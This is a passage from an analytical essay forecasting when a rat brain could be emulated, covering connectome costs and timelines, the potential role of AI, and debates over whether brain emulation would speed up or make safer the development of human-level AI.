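None of the new methods has worked on anything close to a whole mouse brain. The barcode pilot covered about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and the main test of expansion microscopy without barcodes covered even less. PATHFINDER's gain was measured on electron microscope images, so it might be smaller in expanded tissue. E11 Bio planned to image about ten times as much tissue each year as the year before. A mouse brain is 50,000 times the volume of its 2025 pilot, so E11 Bio would get there in 4.7 years, around the middle of 2030, if it kept that pace every year.

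Other forecasts are longer. In a Simons Foundation article (2021), John Ngai, who directs the US BRAIN Initiative, estimated that the technology would need at least five more years before scientists could start building a mouse connectome. Five years later, that work has not begun. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026) reports that researchers expect a mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years, though this may just repeat the identical estimate Wellcome gave three years earlier. Still, the late 2030s look more realistic than 2031, because the five-year plan depends on several untested methods working together at the first attempt.

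### Dates for a fly, a mouse and a human

| | Schons's date for an emulation | Possible delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | 3 to 8 years from early 2026 | Not given | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | Ten years | About $1 billion, or ten times that |
| Human | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years | Tens of billions, or ten times that |

The dates for mouse and human brain emulation depend on success with a smaller animal first. With the full delays, mouse emulation could slip to the late 2040s and human emulation to nearly 2100. Schons says the estimates mix expert conversations, technology trends and guesswork.

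In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave almost the same dates, with fish and fly emulations in three to eight years and a human emulation probably a few decades away. This is weak confirmation, because its article was about the report that Schons led, which the Allen Institute's Anton Arkhipov co-authored. Eon Systems, the company behind the simulated fly, is far more optimistic. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon would need a wiring map that doesn't exist, and the US programme working towards one aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a whole one by 2033. Eon might produce a mouse-sized simulation by 2028, but almost certainly not an emulation.

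Funding is a large part of the uncertainty. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that emulation research receives a few tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, the $1 billion that Schons budgets for a mouse would take about 33 years to spend. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation worldwide. For a human, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* envisions a consortium on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which would cost more than $10 billion and start no sooner than about a decade from now.

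It is also unclear how much these emulations would learn. Schons says any viable emulation needs plasticity, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* says the models he has in mind would probably keep their synapses fixed. If so, his dates are too early for the second premise of the rat route, which requires an emulated rat that learns.

### A timeline for a rat

Recent forecasts don't cover the rat, so any date for it has to start from the mouse. Sandberg could take the latest of the three dates for computing, scanning and neuroscience because those fields advance in parallel. Within a single project, researchers must finish some steps before starting others, so the durations of those steps must be added together. This timeline assumes that a funded rat project follows the first mouse connectome.

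| Step | Fast, years | Slow, years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a mouse connectome | 5 | 15 | Schons; Wellcome and the McGovern Institute |
| Adapt the methods to rats | 1 | 3 | Assumption: staining trials, and retraining software on rat neurons |
| Image a rat brain | 2 | 5 | Slow case: four times Wellcome's 20 microscopes |
| Finish tracing after imaging ends | 1 | 5 | Slow case: 3,000 proofreaders at PATHFINDER's speed |
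| Fit the model and test it | 3 | 10 | Assumption, guided by the gap between Schons's mouse map and mouse emulation |
| Total | 12 | 38 | |

A rat emulation would arrive between 2038 and 2064, counting from the end of 2026. Around 2050 is a fair central guess if someone funds the work, which nobody has yet offered to do. The rat's connectome alone would cost about $0.4–1.4 billion, at four times the new mouse costs. Governments have spent similar amounts on neuroscience before, including about €600 million on the Human Brain Project.

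Fitting and testing is the least certain step. Modellers have had the worm's wiring for 40 years and still haven't produced an accurate simulation of it. If fitting and testing a rat model took that long after the brain was mapped, the slow date would move from 2064 to 2094. Recording from living rats needn't add time, because it can go on while other teams work on the mouse, but measuring the rules for learning might. If each of the five steps had an independent 80% chance of finishing within its slow time, the chance that all five would do so is about a third.

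Starting with the mouse is a better plan than going straight to the rat. Developing the methods on rats could save a project a few years, but it would have four times as much tissue to image on the first attempt and fewer genetic tools.

### What AI could speed up

AI has already cut the largest cost in the mouse estimate, proofreading. More capable systems could also write the simulation software, design experiments and search for settings that fit the recordings. Schons doubts that these gains would compound across the whole project, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Chemistry limits how fast a stain soaks into a brain, and many of the skills take years of laboratory practice.

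Suppose that 10 of the 38 years in the slow timeline are physical work and that AI does everything else ten times as fast:

10 + 28 ÷ 10 = 12.8 years

Even with infinitely fast AI, the physical work would take ten years. A project could shorten this only by doing more of it in parallel, with more microscopes, robots and animals.

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long it would take to emulate a person if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and put its full effort into the task. The most optimistic estimate is about six months, which would require roughly $10 billion of equipment and every step working the first time. The memo gives more than a year as a more realistic estimate. The AI would first have to work out how neurons respond and learn, then check a complete emulation on mice, and only then scan a human brain, because a failed scan would destroy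 the brain without producing a working model.

One of the memo's inputs is that 20 electron microscopes took four years to scan a mouse's brain, but this is only a projection by Zanichelli and colleagues.

Several steps would still require physical work however good the AI was. Fixing, expanding and staining tissue takes at least several weeks, according to the memo. Imaging can go faster only with more equipment, so a three-month scan needs four times as many microscopes as a one-year scan. To measure how neurons learn, researchers might grow them in dishes, stimulate them and then destroy them to read their chemical state. The neurons need one to three months to mature before each batch of tests. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and 100 million measurements might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Detailed simulations of molecules could replace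 some experiments, but at present each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 light microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. Scaling by volume gives about 27 microscopes for a rat brain. The rat brain would yield 2,000 blocks of one cubic millimetre, each needing 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling, so two or three people could process them in a year. These estimates come partly from the memo's AI-written appendix, and they assume a microscope that nobody has built, with the speed of ExA-SPIM and the resolution of LICONN. With such a microscope, scanning a rat brain would be a small job for a world with human-level AI, and most of the remaining time would go on learning how the rat's neurons change and testing the result.

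The memo predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Without help from such AI, emulating a rat brain would take 12 years even on the fast timeline. On this forecast, human-level AI would probably arrive before a rat emulation, and might then make the emulation possible.

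## Would an emulated rat lead to human-level AI?

Suppose that around 2050 a laboratory finishes an emulated rat that sniffs, explores and learns mazes. It would be a great scientific achievement, but it would have only a rat's abilities. Even if researchers ran it faster or made a thousand copies, none of them could do a person's job. The fourth premise of the rat route therefore depends on what researchers do next. They could apply the same method to a human brain, or work out how the rat's brain learns and build AI on those principles.

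### Copying a human brain next

To copy a human brain, researchers would need a way to scan up to 750 times as much tissue as a rat brain contains, measurements of how human neurons differ from rat neurons, a well-preserved human brain and a very rich sponsor. An accurate copy would have human-level intelligence by definition.

The main technical objection is that emulating a rat can't show whether the method reproduces the abilities that matter most in a person, such as language. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treat a mouse or rat emulation as proof that the method can handle a mammal's anatomy. They add a larger mammal before the first human, to check how well memories, skills and individuality survive and to look for safety problems. A careful laboratory would therefore probably move from the rat to something like a monkey, which would take more years and still leave language untested.

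A successful rat emulation might attract the money for a human one. Sandberg and Bostrom expected major investors to wait for solid demonstrations, a plausible route to profit and some assurance about what they would own. They also noted that money can easily buy more microscopes and computers but is less effective at producing an understanding of neurons. A working rat emulation would show that much of this understanding already existed, so extra money could help most at that point. However, the route to profit looks much worse than it did in 2008, because an emulated worker would now have to compete with other AI.

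An emulated rat would also be a warning that a human emulation might follow. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the amount of warning depends on whether scanning, modelling or computing matures last. There would be years of notice if computing came last, but much less if neuroscience did. Sandberg adds that a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after outsiders had dismissed the field for decades, and could quickly lead to many copies. If scanning came last, a few people's brains might be the templates for many emulations.

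A working rat emulation would make the most sudden of these outcomes unlikely. Most of the modelling would be done, and enough chips for a human brain already exist, so scanning would probably be the last step to be finished. On the most optimistic estimate, scanning a human brain would take about 14,000 microscope-years. That is 14 years with 1,000 microscopes, or less than a year and a half with 10,000, but an order for 10,000 specialised microscopes would be hard to hide.

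According to the reading-group notes, one reason to expect a jump anyway is that emulators would be copying a finished technology instead of designing one. The notes compare this to picking the lock on a store of advanced machines, where years of progress yield nothing and then all the machines become available at once. A rat emulation would remove much of the surprise, since it would show that a brain can be emulated.

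### Learning from the rat instead

The other path doesn't require scanning a human brain, so there would be much less warning. If the emulated rat revealed a better way to learn, AI companies could start testing it immediately on chips they already own.

This path assumes that a rat's brain uses general learning methods, that researchers can find them in the emulation, and that these methods would still work in a much larger system and outperform those AI developers already use. Bostrom (2014) suggested in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that a few more basic principles from the brain might be enough. Programmers could combine them with ordinary software to make what he called neuromorphic AI, which borrows from biology without being fully realistic.

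An emulated rat would be an excellent tool for finding such principles. Researchers could save its state before a lesson, then rerun the lesson from that state with one type of synapse disabled and see what changed. Frégnac's objection to Blue Brain would still apply at first, since copying a brain doesn't explain how it works. The greater objection is that the principles may no longer help AI much, since developers have made so much progress without them.

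Investors are nevertheless funding this path. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company developing brain-inspired models meant to use much less power than today's language models. Its investors put in $500 million, roughly 17 times emulation research's annual funding, and valued it at $2.5 billion.

### Running a brain without understanding it

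Both paths change if researchers must understand the rat's brain before they can emulate it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) that they probably must. He contrasts two kinds of program. One is a huge list of neurons, with their measured properties and connections, that no one could make sense of. The other resembles ordinary machine-learning code, with recognisable parts such as a prediction error, and comes with a large file of numbers, taken from the scan, that stores what the individual has learned. Byrnes thinks the second kind is more realistic.

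One of his examples is the release of milk. While a mother suckles her young, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that controls many hormones, fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin. This pattern is easy to describe, but even though researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain, they took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the neurons. In the model that finally worked, published in 2008, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, which normally receive signals.

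Another example is the way animals learn to avoid food that made them sick. They learn this if the nausea comes a few hours after a new taste, but not if it comes within minutes or after several days. The neurons involved seem to keep a chemical record of the taste. This record begins 15 to 30 minutes after the meal and has two parts, one lasting until about three hours after the meal and the other until about eight. Researchers who assumed that a neuron's response depended only on the last few seconds would collect data that made no sense.

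Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many kinds of component as kinds of circuit. The thalamus, for instance, has synapses that join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its signal from a dendrite. People who hope to emulate a brain without understanding it often assume that it has only a few kinds of component, arranged in a vast number of different circuits, which would make measuring the components easier than understanding the brain. Byrnes also thinks that the brain has at most a few thousand functional parts to understand, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes specify it and the rest of the body.

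Sandberg and Bostrom had already given the main reply, which is that an emulation needs only the parts and their interactions. Suppose that synchronised rhythms help the brain combine an object's features into a single concept. A model with accurate neurons and connections would produce those rhythms whether or not its builders knew what they were for. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Byrnes quotes at length, adds that brains evolved to process signals reliably. He therefore expects the physical quantities that carry signals to be mostly isolated from the rest of a cell's activity, and cites the success of artificial ears and eyes as evidence.

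The reply is right in principle, but modellers will get some of the parts wrong and will then have to find out which. Fly researchers could repair their models because they knew what many of the pathways were supposed to do, the kind of knowledge Byrnes has in mind. Hanson's argument also does little to support a forecast for this century, because he expects scientists to understand how individual brain cells handle signals "within a millennium at the most".

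If Byrnes is right, a faithful rat emulation would come with a good explanation of how a mammal's brain learns, and AI developers could use that explanation long before anyone scanned a person. He wishes he were wrong, and would prefer a program that nobody understood and that could only run one kind, intelligent person, because people would struggle to turn it into something dangerous. If they understood the program, they could give its cortex ten times as many neurons or replace its human drives with a drive to maximise a share price. He expects at most a couple of years between the first emulated people and other AI built on the same principles, unless something strange happens.

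A comment on his essay proposes skipping the neurons. Researchers would fill a mouse laboratory with cameras and sensors and train an artificial network to make a digital mouse behave like the real one. They would then train a second network to predict the first one's settings from brain scans. This "mouse matrix" would extend the approach behind the virtual rat of Aldarondo and colleagues. It might produce a convincing animal much sooner, but the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

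### Would emulation make AI safer?

Some people who worry about AI want emulation to come first because an emulated person would begin with human values. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares AI designed from scratch, AI based loosely on the brain, and emulations of particular people. He expects safety to follow a J-shaped curve as AI becomes more like a human brain. Safety falls at first, because brain-like systems are messier and harder to give the right goals, then rises steeply near a full copy, because compassion and other human values come with the brain. Eth doesn't place an emulated rat on this curve, but it would probably be near the bottom because it would have a mammal's messy learning system without human values.

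Eth also hopes that emulated people could help make later AI safe. Society could choose especially ethical and intelligent people to copy, screen the copies using psychology and psychiatry, and run them fast enough to do years of safety research in a short time. He cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think 1,000 times faster than people. The 2026 memo that supplied the earlier estimate of chips per emulation puts the limit on current hardware at about five times human speed, because the chips have to synchronise after every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At 1,000 times human speed, they would have a ten-millionth of a second for each step, but a message takes about ten times that long to cross the network and return.

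Bostrom's book was more doubtful about the benefits. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, an emulation might need to be more accurate to preserve human values than to do useful work, and humans often aren't very nice to begin with. Designed AI would probably still follow emulation, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions. Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear.

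In his 2014 article, Bostrom also predicted that emulation efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted human-like mind. He considers neuromorphic AI undesirable because its developers could succeed without really understanding what they had built.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues against emulation research because of this worry. It argues that a complete human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem would do harm because AI companies would use the partial results. Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their data by training the model to perform well, which would make it more capable without making it more human. Such a model might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually become alien as its inhuman learning rules took effect. A rat emulation that learns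 would fall within this harmful range, since it would contain working mammalian learning rules long before anyone could copy a person.

Eth proposes speeding up the technology that only a true emulation needs. He favours the tiny brain probes that were the biggest technical doubt in the 2014 forecast he co-wrote. He expects these probes to help emulation more than brain-inspired AI, which could probably do without the chemical detail they would record. But he accepts that they would also help brain-inspired AI overtake AI designed from scratch.

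### How far emulation research would speed up AI

The 2026 memo puts a number on this danger. It considers $100 million spent on emulation research before human-level AI exists, and estimates how much sooner that AI would arrive as a result:

days gained = F₁ × F₂ × 365

F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and F₂ is the share of a year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million would buy. To estimate F₁, the memo sorts 20 major advances in AI by how much they owe to brain research. Only two owe it a great deal: the original idea of a neural network and a type of network widely used for images. Five have a weak connection. The other 13 have no connection, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

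Companies also spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, far more than anyone spends on relevant neuroscience. The memo settles on 3% for F₁. It puts relevant neuroscience at $1–2 billion a year, which makes F₂ about 7%:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

The memo's low and high guesses give 0.2 and 4 days. Elsewhere it puts the neuroscience spending at $2–4 billion, which would halve the result.

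This is a reasonable guide to the effect of ordinary funding but a poor one to the effect of a working rat emulation, because the formula assumes that research contributes a little each year in proportion to its budget. The forum essay replies that AI has taken little from brain research because brain research has made little progress, so the past is weak evidence about what a successful project would contribute.

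The memo partly allows for this by considering a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years, which raises F₁ to 10% and the answer to about 2.6 days. But anyone who thinks a rat emulation would make such a discovery nearly certain should count the full five years. Whether it would save any time depends on how good other AI has become by then.

### Emulation next to the AI of 2026

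AI developers have made progress without copying a brain. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The agents still fail at more than half of those tasks, so they can't yet replace the researchers, but they already do expert work. A rat emulation would be no closer to doing that work.

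Running an emulated person would also be expensive. With 40,000 chips at $2 an hour each, one hour would cost $80,000. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would pay for less than two minutes. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, an hour's worth of human thought would cost $16,000, or 80 times the $200 an hour that the memo assumes for a senior professional.

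The cost of running an emulated worker may fall. On the slower of the roadmap's two trends, computing becomes 80 times cheaper in about 12 years, so an emulated worker could be affordable by the time anyone knew how to make one. But cheaper computing would also make other AI cheaper, and that AI doesn't have to reproduce the parts of a brain that control breathing or balance.

The best remaining commercial argument for learning from a rat's brain is that brains are still much more energy-efficient than computer chips. Flourish says that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, according to SiliconANGLE. At that rate, an emulation on 40,000 such cards would use as much energy as about 1.2 million human brains. Emulating a brain on today's chips loses the brain's efficiency, so engineers who want that efficiency would have to find the principles behind it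 and build them into new software or hardware.

### Reasons to continue

The memo finds one situation in which emulated people might still reduce the risks of AI, which is a worldwide pause on other AI development. Suppose that such a pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and that an emulation takes T months to build. Finishing Δ months sooner matters only if the pause would have collapsed during those months. The chance of that is roughly:

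V = Δ × h × e^(−hT)

V is largest when h is 1/T. The memo estimates that $100 million spent in advance would save about 0.3 months of a 12-month project, so even in the best case:

V = 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

It estimates only about a 1% chance of a pause in which emulations would be useful. Those figures are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to make this a good reason to emulate a rat.

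Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, offers a better argument for emulation on the website of Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes it. He starts with a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected better chips, better algorithms and higher spending to multiply the effective computing power behind AI about 100,000-fold in four years. Spending can't keep rising at that rate once a single computing cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, Koene thinks developers will need new ideas, which may have to come from the human brain. He prefers emulation to neuroscience in general because it could show how brain regions that use different methods work together, and let researchers follow a single thought through the actual circuits from beginning to end.

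Koene expected to know within a few years whether AI progress would stall. Two and a half years later there is no sign of that, and the success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled between March and October. Rat emulation is still a fairly cheap hedge against a stall, since a rat connectome would cost about 0.2% to 1.4% of a year's spending on AI research and development. But a rat emulation is unlikely before mid-century, so for the next decade or two any useful ideas would have to come from studying flies, fish and pieces of mouse brain.

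The hedge argument also strengthens the safety worry. If AI progress stalled and the missing idea could be found in the brain, a partial emulation would be worth a lot of money to AI companies, which is the outcome feared in the forum essay. People who share that fear have a reason to oppose the research, however cheap it is.

The scientific case for emulating a rat doesn't depend on how AI develops. A full inventory of a brain's neurons and synapses, which Sandberg and Bostrom compare to a genome, would be useful to researchers even if no one ever ran it as a program. A working emulation would be even more useful, because neuroscientists could repeat an experiment on the same animal in the same state as often as they liked.

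Some of those experiments would involve pain. The 2008 roadmap describes how a virtual body could activate pain receptors when it meets excessive force or heat, and a faithful emulation would react as a living rat does. Zanichelli and colleagues leave ethics and consciousness out of their report. A laboratory with a working emulation would have to decide whether it could suffer before simulating the same injury many times.
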